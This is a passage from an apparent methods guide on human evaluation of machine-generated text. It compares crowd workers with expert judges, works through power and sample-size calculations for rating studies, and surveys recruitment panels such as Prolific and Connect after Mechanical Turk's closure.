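Workers rated the human stories significantly higher for coherence and relevance on day 1, for relevance and likability on day 2, and only for coherence on day 3. Karpinska and colleagues say that the workers failed to distinguish the two sets of stories, which is slightly too strong, because the workers favoured the human stories on at least one quality every day. But the gaps were small, and the qualities changed from day to day. The significance tests probably also overstate the certainty, because they treat all 600 ratings as independent when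 a few workers did much of the rating.

Some workers can hardly have read the stories. Mechanical Turk's timings were too long, because workers often accepted several tasks at once and the clock ran on all of them. The team instead measured the time between each worker's consecutive submissions. According to the platform, one worker averaged 360 seconds per story, but the corrected average was 22 seconds and the median 13. The team removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds. This removed 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On day 2, it raised the human-written stories' coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33.

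#### Side-by-side display

In the next experiment, each worker scored the human story and the GPT-2 story for the same prompt together. Now the workers gave GPT-2 lower scores for coherence, relevance and likability, with a gap of 0.79 points for relevance. Grammar scores were the same for both, and the teachers saw no difference in grammar either.

People probably score relative to what they have just read. A worker who sees only GPT-2 stories gets used to them and gives the better ones a 4, but the same stories look worse next to a human one. Pairing the stories also cost less, since workers earned $0.35 for scoring a pair, compared with $0.40 for scoring two stories separately.

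#### The teachers

Karpinska and colleagues also recruited three English teachers from their own networks. The teachers scored the 200 human stories first and the 200 GPT-2 stories a week later, without learning that a machine had written the second set. They scored the human stories much higher, by 0.65 for coherence, 1.28 for relevance and 0.73 for likability. Three certified teachers hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, repeated the exercise and also scored the human stories significantly higher on those qualities. None of the judges had to guess which stories came from a machine, a separate skill that Clark and colleagues tested in 2021.

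For a study of this size, the crowd's price advantage over teachers mostly disappears once unusable ratings are replaced. Three scores for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 from the first group of teachers and $262.50 from the Upwork teachers. If a researcher had to discard 42% of the crowd ratings and pay for replacements of the same quality, the Mechanical Turk price would rise to about $248.

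The comparison still favours the teachers unfairly. The same three teachers scored all 400 stories, so each could apply one standard throughout, while different workers scored the human and GPT-2 stories. In the side-by-side experiment, where the same workers scored both kinds of story, the gaps between their human and GPT-2 scores were about two-thirds as large as the teachers' on coherence, relevance and likability. So a good part of the teachers' apparent advantage may have come from the design rather than their training. This comparison is rough because the teachers never saw the stories side by side, though they said in interviews that doing so would have helped.

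The teachers also often disagreed with one another. On human stories, their alpha was 0.19 for grammar, 0.14 for coherence and 0.25 for relevance, close to the day 1 workers' 0.21, 0.14 and 0.27. Alpha understates the teachers' agreement on grammar because most scores were high. All three teachers gave the same grammar score to 35.5% of the human stories, compared with 15.5% for the workers. On GPT-2's stories, the teachers' alpha was 0.17 for coherence and slightly below zero for likability. They agreed reasonably well only on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, at 0.54. Two of the teachers later discussed 60 of their worst disagreements and settled about 80% of them. In about one case in five, a teacher had made a mistake the first time.

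The teachers said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent standard, but most workers judged only one or two.

### The case for ordinary readers

These studies all treat the experts' verdict as correct. That is reasonable for translation errors, but less so for whether a text is pleasant or easy to read, since the text may be meant for ordinary readers.

Belz and Reiter (2006), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems*, compared experienced and inexperienced judges of short wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. Nine people with experience of reading such forecasts and 21 without it scored the output of five systems, along with forecasts written by professional forecasters. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.845, and both groups put the same system first and the same two last.

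However, a single non-expert had an average correlation of only 0.496 with the experts' average, compared with 0.799 for a single expert. The 21 non-experts were a good substitute for experts only as a group. Only the experts saw the weather data behind each forecast, so only they could tell whether a forecast was accurate. The correlations are approximate because they are based on just six sets of forecasts.

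Van der Lee and colleagues base their recommendation of large reader studies partly on this study and partly on research by Lentz and de Jong from 1997, which they cite for the point that experts only partly predict readers' reactions. Their main argument is that experts bring their own opinions and biases to a text, which is a problem if the text is meant for the general public. They add that experts can vary so much that an automatic score is sometimes more reliable than one expert. The forecast study is weak evidence for this, because its best automatic score had a correlation of 0.822 with the experts' average, barely above the 0.799 of a single expert.

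The argument for crowd workers holds if the group is large and resembles the intended audience. Three workers are too few to represent the public, and a worker who spends 13 seconds on a story isn't reading it as that audience would. Van der Lee and colleagues also warn that researchers often recruit students or other researchers, whose tastes may be as unusual as an expert's.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

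Generated text has become much better since GPT-2, and in some recent studies experts and ordinary readers had opposite preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate degrees in creative writing to produce excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Language models did the same, either from a prompt alone or after further training on an author's complete works. 28 of the trained writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific compared pairs of human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which.

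The figures below are the estimated share of pairs in which each group chose the machine's excerpt. Those for prompted models come from converting the paper's odds ratios:

| Readers | Prompted, quality | Prompted, style | Further trained, quality | Further trained, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

Trained writers clearly preferred human prose to that of prompted models, while general readers slightly preferred the models' prose. After the models had trained on an author's books, both groups preferred the models' prose, general readers by a wider margin than the writers.

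Chakrabarty and colleagues traced part of the difference to clichés and similar habits of machine prose. Trained writers liked a prompted excerpt less the more confidently detection software identified it as machine-written, and this effect was much weaker among general readers. Chance-corrected agreement on the quality of the prompted excerpts was moderate among the trained writers (0.41) and very low among general readers (0.08). The general readers still showed a clear preference as a group because there were hundreds of them. The trained writers also wrote the human excerpts, and although none judged their own work, they may have favoured the kind of prose they had learned to write.

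*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar result from a closely related design, and the data may overlap. By majority vote, experts preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of the comparisons with prompted models, while lay readers did so in 44%. After the models were trained further, the gap between the groups fell from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points.

The same split explains why earlier studies of machine-written fiction contradict each other. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists some studies in which average readers preferred machine texts, even to poems by Shakespeare and other famous writers, and one in which literary experts preferred a professional writer's work. Its own analysis found two main types of reader, one of which, mostly lay readers, liked texts that were accessible and varied in their language. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*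 (2025) also found that literary experts and enthusiasts judged very short Spanish stories differently, and recommends using both.

For long answers to questions, the results are less one-sided. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), crowd workers compared pairs of answers that drew on retrieved documents, making 47,320 judgments across seven qualities. The team estimated each worker's reliability and gave more weight to the more reliable workers' judgments. Experts checked a sample and found no systematic failure. This is encouraging for crowds, but a sample check can miss mistakes that affect only one kind of text, like the one the summary workers made with the copied baseline.

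Experts have trouble with long technical texts too. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 experts each compared two AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, but with only ten pairs, the difference between 58% and 68% could easily be chance. The low agreement between experts does show that a single expert's preference between two long reports is a weak basis for a conclusion.

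One response is to match experts more closely to the questions, since an expert judging outside their field is an ordinary reader. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares three ways of assigning long answers to judges. In the first, judges received questions at random. In the second, each judge received five questions close to their own field. In the third, each judge wrote five new questions on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and then judged the answers. The third makes superficial judgments less likely because the judge already knows what a good answer has to contain.

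*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts, crowd workers and LLM judges on supportive conversations. In some conversations, one crowd worker read a reply as dismissive while another read it as validating or understanding, but no two experts disagreed in that way on the same conversations. One crowd worker also counted a remark about meeting an old friend as a sign that the speaker was discussing feelings. The workers apparently missed context that the experts noticed, which suggests that training helps people recognise empathy.

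### Choosing judges by the quality

A researcher can choose between experts and crowd workers by asking, for each quality, whose verdict would count if the two groups disagreed.

A study of whether the public will enjoy a story or find a leaflet easy to follow needs judgments from many people in the intended audience. A few experts can't replace them, because the question is about those readers' own responses. Choosing judges of literary merit is harder because trained and general readers want different things. The researcher should decide which group the claim is about, or recruit both and report their judgments separately.

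Judges need to know the subject well enough to spot errors when they assess whether a translation is right, a summary is faithful or medical advice is safe. Preferably, they also mark the specific errors they find. A bigger crowd doesn't help when most of its members overlook the same error.

Coherence and relevance to a prompt lie in between. A careful reader without special training can judge them, and crowds have judged them well when the workers passed a test, had some practice or saw the competing texts side by side. For a few hundred texts, hiring teachers or editors may cost about the same as using a crowd and is usually less trouble. For many thousands, a crowd may be the only affordable choice. Asking a crowd for a single score for overall quality is riskiest, because workers may let smooth writing make up for poor content. Asking about readability and content separately is safer.

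Gillick and Liu recommend including texts that experts have already scored, whatever quality the crowd is judging. The batch should contain at least one text that reads well but is otherwise bad, because their workers misjudged such texts.

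## How many judges and how many texts a study needs

The number of judges and texts a study needs depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect and how much the judges and texts vary. The calculation is simplest for pairwise comparisons.

### Counting votes

Suppose readers prefer system A's summaries 60% of the time. A small study can miss this preference because a few dozen votes may split evenly by chance. Statistical power is the probability that the study detects the preference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. They usually call a result significant if a fair coin would produce one at least that lopsided, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

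If all the votes are independent, the number needed is approximately

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the true share of votes for the better system. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For p = 0.6, the top line is about 1.94 and the bottom line is 0.01, which gives 194 votes.

| True preference | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
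| 65–35 | 85 |
| 60–40 | 194 |
| 55–45 | 783 |
| 52–48 | 4,904 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed, because the formula divides by the square of the lead. The researcher with 100 articles and one vote on each would need 61 wins for a significant result. If the true preference is 60–40, she would reach 61 only about 46% of the time.

Ties raise the number of comparisons a study needs. If judges call 30% of the pairs a tie and the researcher drops those pairs, the study needs about 277 comparisons to collect 194 votes for one system or the other. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that two systems may differ on very few texts, so the statistical test has to handle ties properly.

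Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, use the example of two chatbots, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study detects this preference more than 80% of the time with 100 people, but only about 30% of the time with 25. With 25 people, the preferred chatbot needs at least 18 votes (72%) to reach significance, so every significant result in its favour overstates the true 65%. If researchers publish only significant results, the published differences will be too large on average.

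### Several votes on the same pair

Researchers often ask three people to judge each pair of texts. With 100 pairs, that makes 300 votes, but votes on the same pair are not independent. If system A's summary of an article is clearly better than system B's, all three judges will probably choose it, so the second and third votes add little information about the systems in general.

The correlation between votes on the same pair measures how much they overlap. Suppose it is 0.3. With a 60–40 preference, two judges of the same pair then agree about 66% of the time, compared with 52% if their votes were independent. Dividing the total number of votes by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judges per pair and r is the correlation, gives the equivalent number of independent votes. With three judges per pair, the divisor is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so 300 votes are equivalent to about 188 independent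 ones, just short of the 194 the study needs.

Adding judges to the same 100 pairs soon helps very little. Even with unlimited judges, those pairs are worth at most 100/0.3, or about 333, independent votes. That is more than enough to detect a 60–40 preference, but detecting a 55–45 preference takes 783, which requires at least 235 pairs, however many judges rate each one. The study would need 418 pairs and 1,254 votes with three judges per pair, or 783 pairs and 783 votes with one.

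### Why pool size matters

The calculation so far ignores overlap between votes from the same person, which matters most when a few people judge everything.

Suppose each judge scores both systems' summaries of an article from 1 to 5, and a judgment is the score for A minus the score for B. The variance of the average difference is then approximately

(text variance)/(number of texts) + (judge variance)/(number of judges) + (leftover variance)/(number of judgments)

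Text variance is how much A's advantage changes from article to article, and judge variance is how much it changes from judge to judge. Leftover variance covers everything else, including lapses of attention and a particular judge's reaction to a particular text. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's answer and the true one. A study has 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors.

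The table below uses standard deviations of 0.8 for texts, 0.4 for judges and 1.0 for the leftover variation. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. For the noisier crowd, the judge and leftover values double to 0.8 and 2.0.

| Design | Judgments | Standard error | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, all judging the same 100 texts | 300 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
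| 3 people, all judging the same 1,000 texts | 3,000 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 30 people judging 10 texts each, 100 texts | 300 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 30 noisier people judging 10 texts each, 100 texts | 300 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 30 people judging 10 texts each, 300 texts | 300 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Replacing 3 judges with 30 halves the standard error for the same total number of judgments. Giving the same three judges ten times as much work barely changes it, because differences between judges account for about 85% of the variance in the first design. Even a much noisier crowd of 30 does slightly better than three careful judges. The two three-person rows also understate the uncertainty, because three people give a poor estimate of how much judges differ, and a proper test has to allow for that.

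In the three-person design, an ordinary significance test that treats the 300 judgments as independent would give a standard error of about 0.08 instead of 0.25. Even if A and B were equally good on average, the test would give a significant result more than half the time.

The formula covers only random error. Adding judges does not reduce a bias that most of them share, such as the preference for copied opening sentences in Gillick and Liu's study, so the numbers in the table are useful only if the researcher has chosen judges who can assess the quality in question.

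### What common designs can detect

Card and colleagues looked at what differences real studies could detect. The most common design in their sample of papers from a 2019 conference had three workers and 100 texts. They used six sets of ratings from earlier research, on machine translations, summaries, chat replies and other generated text, to estimate how much judges and texts vary. Then they simulated studies with that much variation and counted how often a statistical test found a real difference.

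All ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. With the larger amounts of variation, which were typical of the datasets, three workers and 100 texts could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.2 or more, equal to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. That is a large gap, since most systems in the six datasets scored within 0.06 of their dataset's average. With the smaller amounts of variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 took at least ten workers on each of the 100 texts.

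The variance formula gives nearly the same answers. In Card and colleagues' high-variance setting, a system's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.14 between texts and 0.11 between workers, and the leftover variation in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.26. A study in which three workers rate both systems on 100 texts can detect a difference of 0.19 with 80% power. Using 1,000 texts lowers this only to 0.18.

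Card and colleagues recommend more workers per text, but every worker in their simulations rated every text, so adding workers per text also enlarged the pool of workers. The simulations therefore can't show which of the two helps. The formula suggests that the size of the pool matters more. With the same variation and the same number of ratings, a study in which 30 people rate ten texts each could detect a difference of 0.09.

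Their simulations are probably too optimistic about small panels. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, criticise their use of a significance threshold suited to large samples, which the makers of the statistical software advise against. The mistake matters most when there are only three judges. Howcroft and Rieser also note that real studies rarely have every judge rate every text.

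### Small differences between good systems

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, asked how many judgments it would take to tell similar systems apart. They used four years of 0-to-100 scores for translations into English from the annual machine translation contest. Because some translations had more than one score, Wei and Jia could split the variation into real differences in quality between translations and noise from the judges.

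In the 2019 data, single scores had a standard deviation of 28.8 points. The standard deviation of the noise was 21.4, and that of true quality was 19.3. Wei and Jia found that even a perfect judge, who always gives a translation its true score, would need at least 10,000 judgments to detect a one-point difference between two systems. This is because some sentences are easier to translate than others, and a sample of sentences may favour one system. The top five Chinese-to-English systems that year were within three points of one another.

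The figure of 10,000 is for 95% power, which is stricter than usual. At 80%, the standard formula for comparing two averages gives about 5,800 judgments per system for the perfect judge and about 13,000 for the contest's real judges. For a difference of three points, the real judges would need about 1,450 per system. These calculations assume the two systems' scores are unrelated. If both systems translate the same sentences and their scores correlate at 0.5, the researcher needs half as many judgments, because a hard sentence lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less.

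Wei and Jia also compared judges by how many of their judgments it took to match one from the perfect judge. The contest's judges needed about 2.2 in 2019. For SummEval's summaries, experts needed 1.2 and crowd workers 1.7, so 1,000 crowd judgments would be equivalent to about 700 from experts. But the method assumes that a group's errors average out to zero, so the perfect judge it compares crowd workers with would share their bias, and SummEval's workers and experts disagreed about which systems were better.

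A human evaluation that is too small can be worse than an automatic score. Wei and Jia found that BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference, was as accurate as 600 human judgments per system at identifying the better of two translation systems. For summaries, even a few expert judgments were much more accurate than any automatic score. Small human studies are therefore hardest to justify where a good automatic score exists.

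### Ratings as ordered categories

Researchers usually average ratings as if the steps on the scale were equal in size, but nobody knows whether the step from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" is larger or smaller than the step from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent". *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) describes a nearly century-long dispute about this practice and argues that the usual averages have no clear meaning.

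Howcroft and Rieser tested whether the practice also reduces statistical power. They compared it with an ordinal model, which assumes that each judge perceives quality on a continuous scale and gives a 4, for example, when the perceived quality falls between two cut-off points. The model estimates the cut-off points from the data instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced. Like the conventional analysis in their comparison, it also accounts for differences among judges and among texts.

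One paper simulated studies with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and three or ten judges per text, with each judge seeing 25 texts. An ordinal analysis always had more statistical power than the conventional one, and with 50 texts per system it did about as well as the conventional analysis did with 100. Its advantage was largest when the judges or texts varied a lot and the systems were similar.

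Taken at face value, the result means that a researcher can double the effective size of a study by changing the analysis. The real gain is probably smaller, because Howcroft and Rieser generated their simulated ratings from an ordinal model, which matches the assumptions of the ordinal analysis. They also ran only 100 simulations per setting, so each power estimate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points. Still, there is little reason not to change the analysis, since it requires no new ratings.

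In the datasets that Howcroft and Rieser used, 9 of the 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three-quarters of a step on the rating scale. With 100 texts and three ratings per text, a study needed an ordinal analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, unless variation was low. Howcroft and Rieser also recommend clearer instructions. One of their datasets repeated an earlier evaluation with more detailed guidance, and the judges agreed more closely.

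### More judges per text or more texts?

With 300 judgments, a researcher could have three people judge each of 100 texts or one person judge each of 300 texts. The variance formula gives a smaller standard error for 300 texts, because it divides the text variance by a larger number and leaves the other terms unchanged. In the earlier table, the standard error fell from 0.12 to 0.10.

*Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) tests how many workers should judge each pair of generated sentences. Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 500 pairs, choosing the more natural of two sentences from different systems. The team then drew smaller samples from these votes and counted how many votes it took to name the better system with 99.9% confidence. They compared one worker per pair with majority votes of five or seven, and with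 a scheme that added a third worker only when the first two disagreed.

Using one worker per pair needed the fewest votes every time. When one system was much better, it took 19 votes on average, compared with 98 for majorities of seven. When the systems were similar, one worker per pair averaged 356 votes and majorities of seven averaged 823 on one day, and 281 and 954 on another. Some of the gap arises because a majority vote counts a 4–3 split the same as a 7–0 one, so keeping all seven votes in the analysis would narrow it.

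The comparison has two other flaws. On the first day, 20% of the samples used all 500 pairs, with one vote on each, without reaching a decision, so the average of 356 is probably too low. The team also checked for a winner after every new vote, using a formula designed for a single check, which makes false winners more likely. Wei and Jia suggest stopping a study early when the result is clear, but only with a method that allows for repeated checks. Neither flaw seems large enough to reverse the ranking of the designs.

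Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They simulated ratings that resembled seven real datasets and created two artificial models. Model A's ratings followed the same pattern as the human ones, while model B's were slightly distorted, so a good test should find A better. For a fixed total number of ratings, the test often worked better with fewer texts and more ratings on each, up to about 100 ratings per text. With 1,000 texts, it needed at least 25 ratings per text to reach significance on their main measure.

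The difference comes from what the two studies measure. Homan and colleagues' main measure is the absolute gap between the average human rating and the average model rating for each text, averaged over all texts. With only a few ratings per text, even a perfect model's average will differ from the human average by chance. Because the measure ignores the direction of these chance gaps, they never cancel out, however many texts there are, and they can hide the small real difference between A and B. More ratings per text make them smaller. If the researcher only wants to know which system has the higher average score, errors in opposite directions do cancel out as the number of texts grows.

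Homan and colleagues found that the best balance between the number of texts and the number of ratings per text depends on the measure. When they counted the texts on which each model came closer to the human average, more texts with fewer ratings each worked better. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to categorical labels. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per text. Other measures may require many more ratings.

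Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that this approach is meant to capture disagreement between people. That requires many judges per text, because three people are too few to show how opinion divides. A comparison of two summarisation systems usually isn't meant to capture disagreement.

#### Keeping track of individual judges

Both of those simulations treat every rating as if it came from a different person, but people rate many texts each, and their habits affect all their ratings. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of simulation on three datasets that identify who gave each rating. In one of them, 17,280 people had rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. The team resampled whole batches, so that each simulated study kept the same overlap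 between judges as the original.

In one simulation, accounting for which judge gave each rating raised the number of ratings needed. The simulation created a worse model by altering 30% of the human labels, and measured accuracy as the share of comments on which a model's most common label matched the human one. Showing that the altered model was worse took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored who had rated what, and 2,500 when it kept each judge's batch of ratings together. On another measure, based on the average gap between model and human ratings, the total rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20.

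The second dataset consists of 350 conversations that all 123 judges rated for safety. With 20% of the labels altered, 25,000 ratings were enough to show a significant difference in accuracy if the simulation ignored the judges' identities, but even 50,000 were too few if it took them into account. The exact numbers are uncertain because the team had to sample the same people and conversations repeatedly to simulate studies larger than the original data.

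These budgets don't carry over directly to judgments of text quality. All three papers mostly use labels for safety, toxicity or offensiveness, on which people may disagree because their values differ, and much of the material is social media posts written by people. The last paper's main result does carry over, because the judge term in the variance formula describes the same effect. A study that ignores which judge gave which rating will look more precise than it is.

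A study that compares two systems by average score or share of votes should spread its judgments over many texts and many people. A few texts with several judges each are still useful for measuring agreement. Many judges per text are needed to measure how opinion on each text divides, or how closely a model reproduces that division.

### Published rules of thumb

Researchers have offered few numbers as general advice. Van der Lee and colleagues recommended at least two judges per text in 2019. In their 2021 survey they declined to recommend a number of texts, because the right number depends on how varied the texts are. Under an older rule in statistics, 30 of anything is enough. That rule seems to date from when people did the calculations by hand, and it does not show what size of difference a study can detect.

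In *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2024) tried to find the minimum number of texts by experiment. Three researchers in the field rated 273 machine-written weather descriptions. The team kept the 246 on which at least two raters roughly agreed and drew many random subsets of different sizes. With 24 descriptions, the subset's scores differed significantly from the full set's in fewer than 10% of draws.

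Small subsets often fail to show a significant difference simply because they are small, so this result is not evidence that 24 texts are enough. About half of the 246 descriptions had a positive rating, and an estimate of that share from 24 texts has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The study also covered only one system, so it can't show how many texts a comparison between two would need. González-Corbelle and colleagues warn that the number will not generalise.

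### Planning a study

A researcher can run a pilot to measure how much judges and texts vary in her own study. In the example of the two summarisation systems, she might have ten people score both systems' summaries of the same 20 articles, which gives her 200 differences between A's score and B's. Twenty articles are too few to show which system is better.

She can estimate the variances with a spreadsheet. The leftover variance is what remains after she removes each judge's and each article's average effect. To estimate the judge variance, she averages the differences for each judge, finds the variance of the ten averages, and subtracts the part due to leftover noise. If the leftover variance is 1.0, that part is 1.0/20 = 0.05, so a variance of 0.21 between the averages gives a judge variance of 0.16. She does the same for the 20 articles, where the noise contributes 1.0/10 = 0.10, so a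 variance of 0.74 gives a text variance of 0.64. These values match the earlier table, where the standard deviations were 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0.

Next, she decides on the smallest difference that would matter to her, such as 0.3 points on the five-point scale. She should not use the difference she saw in the pilot, which may be far from the true one. Dividing 0.3 by 2.8 gives a target standard error of about 0.107. To reach it, she would need about 500 judgments from 50 people with 100 articles, but only 300 judgments from 30 people with 300 articles. If the articles are easy to get, the second plan is better.

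She should repeat the calculation with more pessimistic numbers, because ten judges give only a rough idea of how much judges vary. The true spread between judges' averages could easily be 30% smaller or 80% larger than in the pilot. She also has to allow for discarded judgments. If she discards 42% of them, as Karpinska and colleagues did on average with Mechanical Turk, she has to collect about 520 to keep 300.

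Card and colleagues recommend simulation for designs that the formulas don't cover. The researcher writes a short program that invents a dataset with the difference and variation she expects, then runs her planned statistical test on it. She repeats this thousands of times, and the power is the share of runs in which the test finds the difference in the right direction. This works for ordinal ratings, votes with ties and judges who complete different numbers of tasks. Card and colleagues' simulations took minutes on a laptop, and their code is public, as is Howcroft and Rieser's. The final analysis should be the one she simulated, including its allowance for differences between judges and texts.

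Finally, the researcher reports the power calculation along with the results. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording the details of such studies, asks for the total number of judges, the result of the power calculation and a link to the script used for it. Card and colleagues recommend sharing the anonymised ratings as well. If each rating has a code for the judge who gave it, another researcher with similar texts and judges can use the data to estimate the variances before paying for her own pilot.

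## Where to recruit judges now that Mechanical Turk has closed

For years, researchers usually recruited judges on Mechanical Turk. Amazon stopped accepting new customers there on 30 July 2026 and closed the marketplace permanently on 30 September. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the closure also means that SageMaker Ground Truth, a service for labelling data, and Augmented AI, a service for having people review a model's output, can no longer send work to Mechanical Turk workers.

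Amazon gave no specific reason and named no replacement, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Many researchers had already left. CloudResearch, which began by selling software for running studies on Mechanical Turk, announced in May 2026 that it would retire that software. Its co-chief executive, Robinson, wrote in *Sunsetting the MTurk Toolkit* that the number of researchers using it each day had fallen from thousands at its peak to single digits. He also wrote that the quality of workers' answers began to decline in 2018. CloudResearch sells a rival service, so he stands to gain from this account, but several comparisons of data quality support it.

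### Repeating older studies

Researchers can no longer rerun a Mechanical Turk study with the same workers or with new workers from the same pool. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) points out that the worker accounts belong to Amazon and that no other platform can import them. CloudResearch estimates that its own panel, Connect, shared less than 15% of its members with Mechanical Turk. The old pool also included people with years of practice at small online tasks. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes relying on the platform as a full-time job. If a repeat on another platform gives a different result, the researcher can't tell whether the original was a fluke or the new judges differ from the old ones.

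The decline in the Mechanical Turk workforce, which Robinson dates to 2018, may partly explain why Snow and colleagues got good results there in 2008 and Karpinska and colleagues got poor ones in 2021. The later task was also harder. The decline can't explain every poor result, because Gillick and Liu's workers put the copied opening sentences first in 2010.

The closure is most awkward for half-finished studies. If a researcher scored system A on Mechanical Turk in September and now scores system B on another platform, she can't separate the difference between the systems from the difference between the two groups of judges. Groups of judges can score very differently, as Karpinska and colleagues found with workers from different countries. The researcher should have the new judges score both systems, even though she has already paid for system A's scores.

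Researchers who move a study off Mechanical Turk may also need permission from their ethics board. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln requires those still collecting data to file a change request, even for studies normally exempt from full review (Lee, 2026, *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*). William & Mary asks for a similar update and accepts Prolific as a substitute (*Amazon MTurk Closure*). Amazon will keep transaction histories available until 28 January 2027, so researchers who need payment records should download them before then.

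Old human ratings can still be used. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, August 2026) tested LLM judges against human scores from four existing datasets, including SummEval. Reusing ratings is free and suits a first test of an LLM judge. But it can't show how good a new system is, and the texts in SummEval come from systems that are now years out of date.

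### Research panels

A research panel is a pool of people who have signed up for studies and been vetted by the company that runs the panel. Prolific and Connect are two of the best known.

According to Prolific's own figures, it invites about 13% of applicants from its waiting list and about 55% of those pass the remaining checks, so about 7% of applicants get in. Applicants must show a government identity document and record a live video of themselves, and Prolific repeats the video check at random intervals. CloudResearch screens new Connect members for honesty and attention, allows one account each and blocks repeat submissions from the same internet address. Connect at first had members only in the United States and, according to CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing*, has since added Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is therefore a poor source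 of judges for most languages other than English.

Amazon did little screening of this kind. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026), a study of six recruitment platforms, points out that Mechanical Turk relied mainly on how often requesters had rejected a worker's earlier tasks. Because academics usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, careless workers could keep a good record. That fits Karpinska and colleagues' finding that stricter approval-rate filters made no consistent difference.

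Identity checks confirm that a judge is a real person with one account, but not that she is a nurse. Prolific members report their own education and other background details. Without special approval, Prolific forbids researchers to ask for names, addresses or social media profiles, so they can't look up a professional licence. The practical solution for a study like *MedHalu*, which recruited judges with health degrees through Prolific, is to test the judges' medical knowledge.

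Researchers and panel members communicate through the platform, using code numbers instead of names. Researchers can still invite the same judges back for a second round, and CloudResearch reports that 80% of Connect members return for follow-up sessions. The usual arrangement also gives the researcher more control over the number of judges than Mechanical Turk did, where the total depended on who picked up the tasks. If she opens 30 places and assigns ten articles to each, she knows that 30 people will take part. Connect also offers a version of Mechanical Turk's arrangement, in which she uploads a spreadsheet of texts and asks for several reviews of each. If she uses it, she should check how many rows one person can complete.

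Panels are fast. CloudResearch estimates that a study of 500 people takes one or two hours on Connect, and that samples over 5,000 take two or three days. But a study that fills in an hour depends on who is online at the time. Karpinska and colleagues got different results on different days, so it is sensible to open a few places at a time over several days.

A panel can also supply a small, selected group instead of a crowd. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) needed people to check statements that a language model had inferred about users from their conversations. They tested five Prolific members on 250 statements, judged four reliable and kept three to check the full set of 1,983. The three agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.314.

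### What a panel costs

A researcher pays each judge a reward and the company a percentage on top. The table uses the prices in Prolific's *What is your pricing?* and CloudResearch's *How many participants are you recruiting?*:

| | Prolific | Connect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay per hour | $8 | $7.50 |
| Suggested pay per hour | $12 | $10 |
| Fee for universities and non-profits | 33.3% | 25% |
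| Fee for companies | 42.9% | 40% |
| 15 hours of judging at the suggested pay, university | $240 | $187.50 |
| 15 hours of judging at the suggested pay, company | $257 | $210 |

The last two rows are for the summary study. If one judgment takes three minutes, 30 people judging ten articles each would work half an hour apiece, or 15 hours in total. Smaller panels charge similar rates. MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated* sets a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends $10.

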